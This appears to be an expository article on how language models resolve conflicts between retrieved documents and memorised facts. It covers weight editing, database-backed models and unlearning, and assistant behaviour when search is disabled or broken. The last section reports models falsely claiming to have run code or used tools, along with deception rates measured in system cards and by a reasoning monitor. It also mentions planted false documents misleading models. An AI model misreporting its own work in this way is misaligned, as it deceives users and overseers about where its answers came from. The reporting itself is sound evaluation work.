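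These results show that a single rate of "following the document" is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers posed the question. They support the explanation of the original dispute less directly, because the experiment used the same kind of blunt sentence throughout and never varied its coherence. That explanation rests on the earlier studies. Jeripity Venkata summarizes Longpre's finding as models keeping their trained answer 47% of the time, but the ratios in Longpre's paper range from 1.5% to over 50%, depending on the questions and model size. In the experiment, the models also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document, so on many questions they had no correct answer for the sentence to override.

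The paper also cites *Task Matters* (2025), which found that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it also saw a highly plausible passage that contradicted the truth. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 resisted the wrong sentence in over 90% of such cases. The models and questions differed, and a random name in one bare sentence is much easier to dismiss than a plausible passage. An instruction that works against crude errors may therefore fail against convincing ones.

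### How far the findings travel

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on 31 open models from four families. Each prompt stated a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. The main test had 47,299 prompts, covering 218 countries with many false capitals for each. The researchers added smaller sets on athletes' sports, authors of books, companies and official languages.

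Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, as in Longpre's study, although the strength of the trend varied by family. Part of the reason is that small models know less. Several could not name the author of any book in the set without help, so they had no memorised answer to prefer over the prompt. In 17 of the 31 models, the real capital was given more often for better-known countries, but this effect disappeared in the largest model, Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning for use as an assistant made some families rely more on the prompt and others more on memory.

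This study did vary coherence, by replacing the bare sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. The change made all 31 models more likely to give the false capital, typically by 19 percentage points, which supports Xie's explanation. But a paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, had a similar effect in the medium and large models of the Pythia family. In one of them, the share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29% to 93%. In other families, the same paragraph could lower that share by up to 39 points. In an extreme case, the wording of the question alone could shift the use of memorised answers by 80 points or more. To learn whether a particular system will follow its documents, an operator would therefore do better to test it on the system's own documents and questions than to rely on a published average.

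Adding passages can also make small models lose answers they already knew. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested models with 360 million to 8 billion weights. For four of them, Pandey separated the questions each model could answer alone from those it couldn't, then added either search results or a passage guaranteed to contain the words of the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B kept 48.8% of its correct answers with the search results and 58.4% with the guaranteed passage. Even with the guaranteed passage, it correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had missed alone. The search results lowered its overall score by about three points. Telling a smaller model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference.

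These figures probably overstate the problem. Pandey ran the four models in a compressed form and marked correct answers wrong if they were too wordy. Allowing for the wording would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The paper's largest loss, 100% in the smallest model, rests on 11 questions. The guaranteed passages are also doubtful. Pandey found one for 76% of the questions by looking for the answer's words, but his best search method put an answer-bearing passage among its top 20 results for only 23%. Many of the guaranteed passages may therefore have contained the right name without answering the question. The small models in *NanoKnow*, by contrast, gained a lot from a passage containing the answer. Pandey's results still give an office reason to test a small model with its files before pairing the two, as DSK suggests it might, because the passages could make the model miss questions it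 already answers correctly.

The kind of fact also matters. Augenstein describes tests in which her group compared facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Supplied text altered the models' answers most easily for facts that never change and least easily for facts that change often, which is a problem for anyone keeping a list of world leaders up to date. Jeripity Venkata looked for the same pattern by counting how often people had edited each subject's Wikidata entry and found no effect, but his questions were mostly about films and books, where facts such as the director's name stay the same.

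### Changing the weights instead

An operator can also try to put the new fact into the weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews several methods, including ROME, which changes one association at a time, and MEMIT, which extends the approach to tens of thousands. Both work on middle layers of the model, which take in a vector for the subject and output a vector that carries information about it.

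Suppose $k^*$ is the vector for "Norrvik Shipping" when it reaches the chosen layer, and $W$ is the matrix of weights that transforms it. The output $Wk^*$ currently leads the model to "Marta Lind". The method first finds an output $v^*$ that would lead it to "Jonas Weir" and then replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk^*)\,u^{\top}, \qquad \text{where } u^{\top}k^* = 1.$$

Applying the new matrix to Norrvik's vector gives $W'k^* = Wk^* + (v^* - Wk^*) = v^*$, as intended. For any other subject with vector $k$, the output shifts by $(v^* - Wk^*)\,(u^{\top}k)$, the same correction scaled by $u^{\top}k$. ROME chooses $u$ to keep $u^{\top}k$ small for ordinary text.

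The number is rarely exactly zero, so every edit slightly disturbs other subjects, especially those whose vectors resemble Norrvik's. The disturbances add up, and Zhang and colleagues report that long series or large batches of edits readily spill over into unrelated knowledge. The formula also helps explain why an edit often doesn't carry over to related facts. The correction takes effect when "Norrvik Shipping" is the subject. If an employee asks which company Jonas Weir runs, a different vector enters the layer, and the edit wasn't designed for it. The edit also doesn't change what the model has learned separately about who signs Norrvik's contracts. Elhelo and colleagues' results suggest that the old name may also survive in other question formats.

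Cohen, Biran and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits (2024) to test whether an edit carries over to related facts. They found that the editing methods of the time often failed to make consistent changes, and that stating the new fact in the model's input worked better. Ordinary training on new facts has a similar weakness. In one example from *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen3 model on two invented facts, that Sebastian I is the British head of state and that Eleanor Sterling leads the British government, using only direct questions about single facts. Although both facts were in its weights, the model didn't combine them when asked who leads the government of the country where Sebastian I is head of state. It reasoned about Spain and settled on someone called Sofia Carrasco.

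Newer training text does not necessarily displace the old answer either. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) collects cases in which a model asked in the usual way who holds a post, such as head of state, chief executive or head coach, names the former holder, but names the current one when the question refers to time. In these cases, the weights hold both names and the outdated one is the default. An auditor who asks only the plain question could therefore wrongly conclude that the model never learned of the change. The paper selected its examples for this behaviour, so they don't show how common it is.

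A fact in the input avoids some of these difficulties, because a capable model can reason from it along with the rest of the input. The weights also stay unchanged, so an operator can undo a mistaken change by restoring the old file. But the retriever has to find the fact every time, and it may miss a press release about a change of leadership when the question is who signs Norrvik's contracts. The Orbán case also shows that a model can have the right passage in its input and still miss the consequence. Zhang and colleagues recommend trying external storage first and editing the weights in small steps. The evidence about consequences seems to support that order.

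### When the document is wrong

Most of these experiments count following the document as success, which is right for an operator who has just replaced an index. But many of the experiments used false documents. Xie and colleagues found that their passages often led models away from correct answers, and warned that a malicious tool could deceive a model in the same way. On this view, a model is sometimes right to keep its own answer, and a low memorization ratio measures how readily a model accepts false documents as well as updated ones.

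ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, tests this by putting false values, such as a wrong drug dose, into otherwise ordinary documents. The models often gave up correct answers for the false ones, but less readily as the false value moved further from the truth. Longpre and colleagues saw something similar in 2021 when they replaced answers that were numbers or dates with names or other text. On questions resembling its training data, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time. This gives some protection against absurd errors, but a dose that is wrong by a factor of two is more dangerous because it looks reasonable.

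The dispute is about whether a model can distinguish a document that is newer than its training from one that is mistaken. Both contradict the weights, and the weights alone can't show which is which. The cues that models respond to are poor guides, since a fluent passage may be false and a famous office-holder may still lose an election. The pattern Augenstein describes is nearly the reverse of what we would want, because a claim that a never-changing fact has changed deserves the most suspicion, and a claim that a country has a new prime minister deserves relatively little.

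One response is to have the system signal the conflict. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small component that scores how well a passage matches the question in topic and in fact, and whether the model could probably answer without the passage. The model receives these scores along with the passage. Compared with ordinary prompting, this cut the rate at which misleading passages overrode the model by 29.3 percentage points and made the model better at using passages to fill gaps in its knowledge. An auditor can inspect the scores as well as the answer. But the component learned to detect factual conflicts from pairs of statements built on Wikidata, and it may not recognise that a surprising statement is simply recent.

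The model's confidence is an easier signal to get. In about three quarters of the cases that resembled its training data, Longpre and colleagues' model was less sure of its answer when the passage conflicted with what it had learned. A system could decline to answer when its confidence falls below some threshold, though they point out that this only replaces wrong answers with missing ones. At Norrvik, showing the employee both names, with the date of each document, and letting a person decide might be more useful.

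How far a system should follow its documents also depends on who controls them. If a company has dated and checked its files, it has a strong case for having the model follow them even when they contradict its training, because someone can fix a mistake in a file once for all later questions. If the passages come from an open web search, the same policy lets anyone whose page ranks well change the answer. A later section covers documents that attackers plant to do this. An operator can use instructions to set a different rule for each kind of source, but the GPT-5.2 result suggests that a model may still follow a plausible false passage on tasks that call for its own knowledge.

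## Limited-memory models: facts moved to a database during training

Replacing a document leaves the old fact in the weights, and models sometimes go back to it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues at Cornell University (2025) tried to keep such facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, they trained small models to look up specific facts in a database as they write, and changed the training so that memorising those facts brings little benefit. They later changed "large" to "limited" in the models' name and kept the abbreviation, LMLM.

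The design separates common knowledge from specific knowledge. The fact that every person has a mother and a date and place of birth is useful in any biography, so it belongs in the weights. Napoleon's date of birth, August 15, 1769, is useful only in text about Napoleon, so it goes into the database.

### The recipe, on one sentence

The researchers first had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small sample of passages, writing each as an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, Birth Date, August 15, 1769. GPT-4o had read each passage in full, so some of its lookups depended on information that appeared later in the text, and a model that writes from left to right could not have produced them. The researchers briefly trained a second model on the annotations and discarded the lookups that were hardest for it to predict. They then trained a third model on the cleaned sample and used it to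 annotate the entire training corpus, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The facts it marked became a database of 54.6 million entries.

The annotated corpus contains a lookup just before each fact. The Napoleon sentence then consists of these pieces:

| Piece of the training text | Does it count in the loss? |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes |
| A marker that opens a lookup | Yes |
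| The query: Napoleon, Birth Date | Yes |
| A marker that requests the value | Yes |
| "August 15, 1769", as the database returns it | No |
| A marker that closes the lookup | No |
| "August 15, 1769", as the sentence continues | Yes |

The *loss* is the number that training tries to reduce. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $V$ is the set of positions that hold returned values and closing markers, the loss is

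$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Each counted token adds nothing to the loss if the model was certain of it, and more as its probability falls. Suppose an ordinary model gives Napoleon's birth date a probability of 0.001. The date then adds 6.9 to the loss, and training stores the date in the weights by adjusting them to reduce that number. In the LMLM, the returned date adds nothing, however badly the model would have predicted it. The second copy does count, but it comes right after the first, so the model can repeat it. At a probability of 0.95, it adds only 0.05. The query also counts, so the model learns to query the database for a birth date at that point in a sentence.

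This removes most of the pressure to memorise the date, but it doesn't make memorising impossible. The weights also learn, in the usual way, any fact that the annotating model missed.

When the finished model writes, it produces the opening marker and a query, and the system searches the database for the entry closest in meaning, so slightly different wording can still match. The system inserts that entry's value into the text, and the model continues writing. If no entry is close enough, the system inserts "unknown", a case the training did not cover.

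The main test was FActScore, in which a model writes biographies and software checks what share of the claims a trusted source supports. An LMLM with 382 million weights scored 31.9%, against 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same design trained on the same articles. Llama 2, with seven billion weights, scored 34.0%. The researchers raised the probability of the lookup markers during this test. Average scores on five tests of language understanding were almost identical, at 37.8% and 37.7%, but random guessing would have scored 30.7%, so those tests could have shown only a small loss.

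### Queries without words

In July 2026 the Cornell group published a successor, *Co-LMLM*. Its database entries can be any short stretch of text and no longer have to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. The model also no longer writes a query. When it produces the marker for a fact, the system takes the *hidden state* at that point, the list of numbers the model's last layer has computed from the text so far, and searches for the entry whose stored vector is nearest.

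The model has to learn hidden states that work as queries. For each fact in the training text, a small program writes a question, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and the model turns that into a vector too. A second term in the loss then rewards the model for placing the fact's hidden state $f$ closer to the vector of its own question, $q$, than to the other questions $q_k$ in the same batch:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(f \cdot q/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(f \cdot q_k/\tau)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07.$$

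If $f \cdot q$ is 0.9 and the only other question scores 0.6, the fraction is about 0.986 and the term is close to zero. If both score 0.9, the fraction is one half and the term is 0.69. The full loss averages this term with the same term computed from question to fact, then adds a quarter of that average to the ordinary loss, which still leaves out the facts themselves.

To build the index, a program runs the trained model over the corpus and stores the hidden state at every fact, together with the exact words. Wikipedia produced about 240 million entries, and adding FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, brought the total to 2.2 billion. The larger index made the model much better at predicting held-out web pages and barely changed the results on encyclopedia articles, so the extra entries did not interfere with the search. Forming a query took about 2 milliseconds, compared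 with nearly 29 for a version that wrote its questions out in words, and that version also scored far lower on factual tests.

The change makes auditing harder. A person can read the original LMLM's query and can search its database for every entry about Napoleon. Co-LMLM's query is a vector, and an entry may contain only "August 15, 1769", connected to Napoleon only by its vector and a link to the source document. Drexler's proposal had a worse version of this problem, because the content itself would have been vectors. The database is also tied to one set of weights. Further training would change the queries but not the stored vectors, and *Co-LMLM* leaves open how to adapt the index.

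### With the database switched off

If the facts are no longer in the weights, the model should do badly without its database. The researchers tested this by preventing the model from producing the fact marker, so it had to write everything unaided. The table shows results for models with 360 million weights trained only on Wikipedia. The ordinary model has the same size, design and training text.

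| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, database off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
| PopQA (rarely viewed subjects) | 16.2% | 46.5% | 13.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard questions with one answer) | 0.3% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

The most striking result, the fall on SimpleQA from 21.2% to 0.7%, shows that nearly all the correct answers came from the database. But it is weak evidence that the new training kept facts out of the weights, because an ordinary model of this size answered only three of the 1,000 questions, so there was almost nothing to keep out.

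T-REx is more informative, because the ordinary model got many of the answers right. Without its database, Co-LMLM still completed 27.4% of the statements correctly, about three fifths of the ordinary model's score. Some of these answers may be guesses. For example, one item gives a man's name and birth year and describes him as an Indian, and the correct next word is "actor". A model trained on many biographies could get this right without any information about him. The scores can't separate such guesses from remembered facts, so 27.4% is better read as a measure of how well the model completes factual sentences without its database than as a count of the facts stored in its weights.

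On FActScore, by contrast, Co-LMLM's biographies were more accurate than the ordinary model's with the database off, 18.7% against 10.0%. FActScore measures the share of claims that are correct, so a model can score higher by making fewer or vaguer claims, and the score alone doesn't show whether that happened. Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-weight model had behaved more as one would expect. Its score fell from 31.9% to 12.8% without the database, slightly below its ordinary counterpart's. Their smallest model, also without the database, still scored above its ordinary counterpart.

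Training on more text left more facts in the weights. A second Co-LMLM of the same size trained on an additional 90 billion tokens of web pages. With the database off, it scored 9.2% on TriviaQA, compared with 6.0% for the first model, and 33.3% on T-REx, compared with 27.4%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but commercial models learn from trillions of tokens and may keep more facts in their weights.

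Some facts stay in the weights by design. The instructions for marking facts exclude anything an educated adult would know without looking it up, such as that Paris is the capital of France, so Co-LMLM learns that fact the way any language model does. A few other facts stay by mistake. In a check of 25 articles, the annotating programs missed 19 of 723 facts. Blocking the marker shows only what the model writes when it can't look anything up, and someone with the weights might recover more by training them further.

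Even so, this differs from switching off search in an ordinary assistant, which still has everything its weights memorised. On TriviaQA, the Co-LMLM trained on web pages scored 9.2% unaided, about half the 18.6% of its ordinary counterpart.

### What the database replaces, and what it does not

These models can also be used to test how much training a database can replace. The Co-LMLM trained on web pages predicted held-out text better than SmolLM2-360M, a public model of the same size trained on more than 40 times as much text. It scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, against 1.4% for that model and 2.1% for a SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights. But the larger SmolLM2 scored higher on ordinary trivia (45.1% to 36.9%) and on language understanding (an average of 69.9% to 55.1%). The database made up for rare facts that a small model can't hold, but it did not supply the general competence that comes from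 more weights and more text.

*Co-LMLM* reports that its model's 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a public leaderboard. The benchmark is meant to measure knowledge stored in the weights, so this compares a model that can look up facts with one answering from memory. Ordinary retrieval is a fairer comparison. Given four Wikipedia passages, an ordinary model trained on the same text improved from 1.3% to 15.3% on SimpleQA and from 50.5% to 86.4% on T-REx, where it scored far above Co-LMLM alone. Co-LMLM kept a large lead on rarely viewed subjects, 50.6% to 33.9%, and combining the two methods worked best. Someone who wants only accurate answers can therefore get much of the gain from plain RAG, while the special training matters more to someone who also cares which facts the weights hold.

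Co-LMLM's errors also differ from those of ordinary RAG. It got 45 of 100 sampled PopQA questions wrong. In 32 of these, the search returned the wrong entry, and in 12 the model failed to look up the answer. It retrieved the right answer but didn't use it only once. The models in the previous section were often given the right passage but answered from memory.

The missed lookups are a problem for control as well as accuracy. When asked who wrote the screenplay of the film *Mary's Ankle*, the model looked up the year, genre and director, but not the screenwriter. Anything it writes without the relevant lookup comes from its weights and can't be traced to a database entry. Forcing a lookup before every answer recovered the screenwriter and raised scores by up to 9.3 points. Across the full set of PopQA questions, however, it corrected 101 wrong answers and made 63 correct ones wrong.

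### Deleting ten invented authors

Both Cornell papers test deletion on TOFU, a 2024 benchmark by Pratyush Maini and colleagues with 20 questions about each of 200 fictional authors. The model first learns about all 200 and must then forget some of them, in this case ten (5%). Ideally, it behaves as if it had only ever learned about the other 190, so the benchmark trains a second model on only those 190 and compares the two with a statistical test. A p-value above 0.05 means that the test showed no significant difference between them. A separate score, *model utility*, measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general.

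Zhao and colleagues deleted the ten authors' entries from the database. Without further training, the model passed the statistical test and its utility did not fall. They compared this with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a leading unlearning method that trains a model to make unwanted answers less likely. NPO lowered the model's utility and damaged its answers about authors it was supposed to remember. *Co-LMLM* reports the same pattern with its own model.

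The comparison is useful but uneven, because NPO had to remove facts about the ten authors from a model that had memorised them. The LMLM had learned about the authors with the answers left out of the loss, so it had never been trained to memorise those answers. The test is therefore better evidence of how much trouble memorising causes later than of which method an operator should use on a model that already exists. Some of the utility scores also use different stretches of text for the two methods, and Zhao and colleagues warn that those scores are not directly comparable.

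Invented authors are also the easiest case for deletion. Zhao and colleagues started from Llama 3.2, an ordinary pretrained model, so facts about a real novelist would have been in the weights before the database existed. They also assumed that the database held everything the benchmark teaches about each author. With real text, someone deleting a fact has to find every entry that reveals it. Co-LMLM's index stores one entry for each place where a fact appears, so a well-known company's chief executive could be in it thousands of times. After an entry is deleted, the search may return the next-nearest one, and if none is near enough, Co-LMLM answers from its weights instead of abstaining.

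### Adding lookups to a finished model

Few organisations can train a language model from scratch. *KARLA* (June 2026), by researchers at Télécom Paris, adds the same kind of lookup to a model that has already been trained. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights on paragraphs with lookups built in, again leaving the returned values out of the loss. The facts came from existing databases, chiefly YAGO, a general collection of about 109 million facts. Each of YAGO's 99 usable relations, such as a place's population, became a single new token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist, and adding a new relation requires more training.

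When facts in the database change, KARLA usually gives the new answer without retraining. The researchers tested this by giving 400 people, places and things in YAGO all the facts of another of the same type, so that Paris, for example, could have London's population and area. Using KARLA, Qwen3 with four billion weights gave the new answer 96.1% of the time straight after the change. With the database's facts about the subject placed in its input instead, as RAG does, the model gave the new answer 87.3% of the time. For the most popular subjects, about which its weights presumably held the firmest answers, the rate was only 77.8%, compared with 95.6% for KARLA. KARLA's remaining errors came mostly from asking for the wrong relation or the wrong subject.

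Deleting a database entry does not remove anything from Qwen3's weights, which still hold the original facts. With an empty database, KARLA's PopQA scores were within 1.4 points of the unmodified model's at every size. During training, the researchers made one lookup in ten fail so that the model would learn to fall back on what it remembered. That is sensible for a system meant to answer as many questions as possible, but an operator who deletes an entry gets the old answer back if the weights have it. The output does record that the lookup failed, so an auditor can at least see which statements came from the database.

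### Why weights run out of room

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to keep facts outside. Take a model with $P$ weights, each stored in $b$ bits. It can be in at most $2^{bP}$ different states. Now take a table that lists several attributes for each of $N$ people, where attribute $a$ has $|V_a|$ possible values. To be able to memorise any such table, the model needs a different state for each one, so

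$$2^{bP} \ge \Big(\prod_a |V_a|\Big)^{N}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad P \ge \frac{N}{b}\sum_a \log_2 |V_a|.$$

Their experiments used each person's birthplace (7 possible values), birth date (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100). Storing all four takes about 31 bits per person, the sum of the base-2 logarithms of those counts. At two bits per weight, an estimate cited in *KARLA*, each person takes up nearly 16 weights and a million people nearly 16 million.

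A model that looks facts up has no such limit. Houliston and colleagues prove that a network of at most eight layers can answer questions about any number of people listed in a table, provided it can query that table. The network only has to identify which attribute the question is about, copy the person's name into a query and copy the result into the answer. The number of weights it needs depends on the number of attributes, not the number of people.

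In small experiments, models without a database needed roughly eight more weights for each extra fact, while models with a database stopped needing more at around 1,000 facts. With fewer facts than that, the models memorised the answers even though they could query the database, and they failed when the researchers swapped in a different database. So giving a model a lookup tool during training doesn't ensure that it will rely on the tool. If the facts fit in the weights, memorising may be easier to learn, which is a reason to leave the returned values out of the loss.

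The researchers also fine-tuned existing models with up to eight billion weights. Memorising up to 50,000 new facts made the models, especially the small ones, worse at a test of everyday reasoning, while learning to use the lookup barely affected that ability. However, the proof assumes a database that always returns the right value, and it shows that a suitable network exists without showing that training will find it. The limit on memorising also assumes that the facts don't follow from one another. When the researchers gave members of the same family the same birthplace and address, the models needed fewer weights because one pattern replaced many separate facts.

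### A small core, and skills

In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this idea a popular name, the "cognitive core". He described a model with a few billion weights that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as it can in return for capability, runs on a personal computer and looks up what it doesn't know. He has also suggested that large models may rely too heavily on what they have memorised. The cognitive core is still a proposal, and the LMLM experiments support only part of it. They show that small models can leave many specific facts to a database without obvious damage to their language, but experiments at 360 million weights can't show that a model would reason well with so little knowledge of its own.

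A model needs some knowledge to look things up. When *KARLA* removed the one-line descriptions that came with each subject, the models' PopQA scores fell by 13 to 23 points, although the database still held all the answers. Without some information about what a subject was, the models could not work out what to look up about it. *KARLA* concludes that retrieval and parametric knowledge are entangled, and that one can't simply replace the other. Clancey found something similar in MYCIN, whose rules took a lot of medical understanding for granted.

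Skills are even harder to move out of the weights, because the training method depends on marking the text that states a fact and leaving it out of the loss. Napoleon's date of birth is easy to mark, but the ability to follow an argument or summarise a contract affects nearly every token a model writes, so there is no separate stretch of text to mark. Tools can take over some skills, as a code runner does with arithmetic, but the model still has to recognise that a problem calls for arithmetic and set it up correctly. A database can also hold written instructions, but the model needs skill to carry them out.

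Only some of what people want to control is therefore easy to move out of the weights. Home addresses, salaries and the names of office-holders are arbitrary facts, and both the theorem and the experiments suggest that they belong in a database. Knowing how to break into a computer network or make a dangerous chemical depends heavily on method and general science, much of which the annotation instructions would leave in the weights. Separating that kind of capability takes other techniques, such as leaving whole subjects out of the training text or confining them to removable parts of the weights.

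## What assistants do when search is switched off, broken or filtered

Most organisations use a finished model whose weights already hold many facts, and they control it by choosing what it can look up. The operator may switch the search tool off, the tool may fail in the middle of a task, or a filter may remove some results before the model receives them. In each case the assistant can answer from its weights, decline to answer, or write as if it had looked something up. Which of these it does depends largely on how the developer trained the model and on whether the model gets any sign that something is missing.

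### Search switched off

ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, but many outside developers who build on OpenAI's models don't use it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, therefore includes tests without browsing. One uses the hard questions of SimpleQA. The card gives the shares of right and wrong answers. These don't always add up to 100%, and the model presumably declined to answer the rest. The last column subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones.

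| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | Remainder | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 8 |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | −1 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | −8 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | −20 |

The two "mini" models, small reasoning models from successive generations, got nearly the same number of questions right. The older one, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer and was wrong on three questions in four. Its successor declined about half the questions and was wrong on a quarter. If the two models knew about equally much, declining more often lowered the share of right answers by two percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 49. The large models changed far less, and gpt-5-thinking still answered nearly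 every question it didn't know the answer to.

Scoring helps explain why models guess. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and declining scores zero. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p - \lambda(1 - p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}.$$

A test that counts only right answers sets $\lambda$ to zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns, the model should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. For a drug dose, where a mistake might do nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

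AA-Omniscience, a test of recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers and is scored from −100 to 100. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 54. If the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, that model could have answered up to 23% of the questions wrongly.

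Long answers look much more accurate than these short ones. OpenAI also had its models write at length about concepts and about people and places, using a test called LongFact, and write biographies, using one called FActScore. One copy of o3 then split each answer into separate claims, and another checked the claims on the web. The figures below show the share of claims that were wrong and come from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

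| Subject of the answer | gpt-5-thinking, browsing on | gpt-5-thinking, browsing off | o3, browsing on | o3, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| People and places | 0.8% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Biographies | 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 24.2% |

Losing web access mattered most for biographies, which are full of dates and job titles. On the other subjects, gpt-5-thinking could write several accurate paragraphs from its weights. But it answered 40% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, probably because it can choose which facts to include in a long answer, whereas a SimpleQA question requires a specific one, such as a year.

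The choice of questions can affect error rates more than browsing does. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers prompts representative of real conversations, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong. The same model had a lower error rate without browsing in each of the three long-answer tests. Operators who want to know what switching off search will do should therefore test it on the questions their users ask.

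References to academic papers are a harder case, because a citation implies that somebody looked the paper up. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, a *Nature* passage reprinted on the website Human Progress, quotes the researcher Akari Asai and reports that GPT-5 got 39% of its citations wrong without internet access, about half as many as GPT-4o. Readers can check a citation more easily than most claims, but a plausible one makes an answer from memory look like research.

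### Search that fails

A model can also write that it used a tool it didn't have. In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that an early version of o3, tested without any means of running code, often wrote that it had run some. In one conversation it wrote that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers across. Transluce suggested, as a partial explanation, that the system discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how the model had reached an answer, it had no record to consult and produced a plausible story.

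OpenAI acknowledged the problem in the GPT-5 card and described how it had trained the model to avoid it. OpenAI gave the model tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. For some tasks, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return error codes. For others, it removed an image the user was asking about or set a programming task that needed network access the model didn't have. It then compared gpt-5-thinking with o3.

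| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing tool broken: deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about charts, with the images removed: deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Programming tasks with an obstacle: deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench: unanswerable questions on which the model abstained | 44% | 53% |

The large improvements are on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, contains questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as a false assumption or a missing detail. The gain on that test was nine points, and gpt-5-thinking still answered almost half the questions it should have declined. Teaching a model to report a broken tool therefore seems to only slightly improve its general ability to notice that it lacks information.

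The card also describes a monitor that read the models' private reasoning in a large sample of realistic conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. gpt-5-thinking did worse in one category because it more often left out sources when its instructions required them, though many of those answers had no relevant source to cite. When an answer comes from the weights, a missing citation at least misleads an auditor less than an invented one.

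A year later the same failure was still common in a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the model gets a task that would normally need search, and OpenAI measures how often its final message fails to mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. When OpenAI instead gave Astra simulated deadlines, from four minutes to a year, the rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.3%.

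These figures come from a slightly revised version of the test. On the original version, OpenAI reported only a tenfold gap between the two models. Both versions left out the standard instructions that OpenAI's products use to discourage such answers, so users would probably have seen fewer of them. The GPT-5 and GPT-6 tests define failure differently, so 11% and 77.8% are not evidence of a trend. Still, the high rate for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that developers have to test every new model for this behaviour, even after training has reduced it in an old one. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 November.

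Anthropic runs similar tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, separates factual hallucinations, which are false statements about the world, from input hallucinations, which concern what the model has been given. Anthropic measures the second kind with prompts that request a tool the model doesn't have or refer to missing text. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), that model scored 89.5% on the unavailable-tool prompts, so it behaved as if it had the tool on roughly one in ten. The figure comes from Anthropic, and the article says it could not verify the company's results.

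All these tests measure whether the assistant is honest about its tools, not where the rest of its answer came from. A model that writes "I couldn't search, but as far as I know the answer is Marta Lind" passes OpenAI's broken-search test because it has told the user what is missing, even though it answered entirely from its weights. That is good behaviour if the search engine has crashed, but it doesn't help an operator who switched search off to keep the answer from the user.

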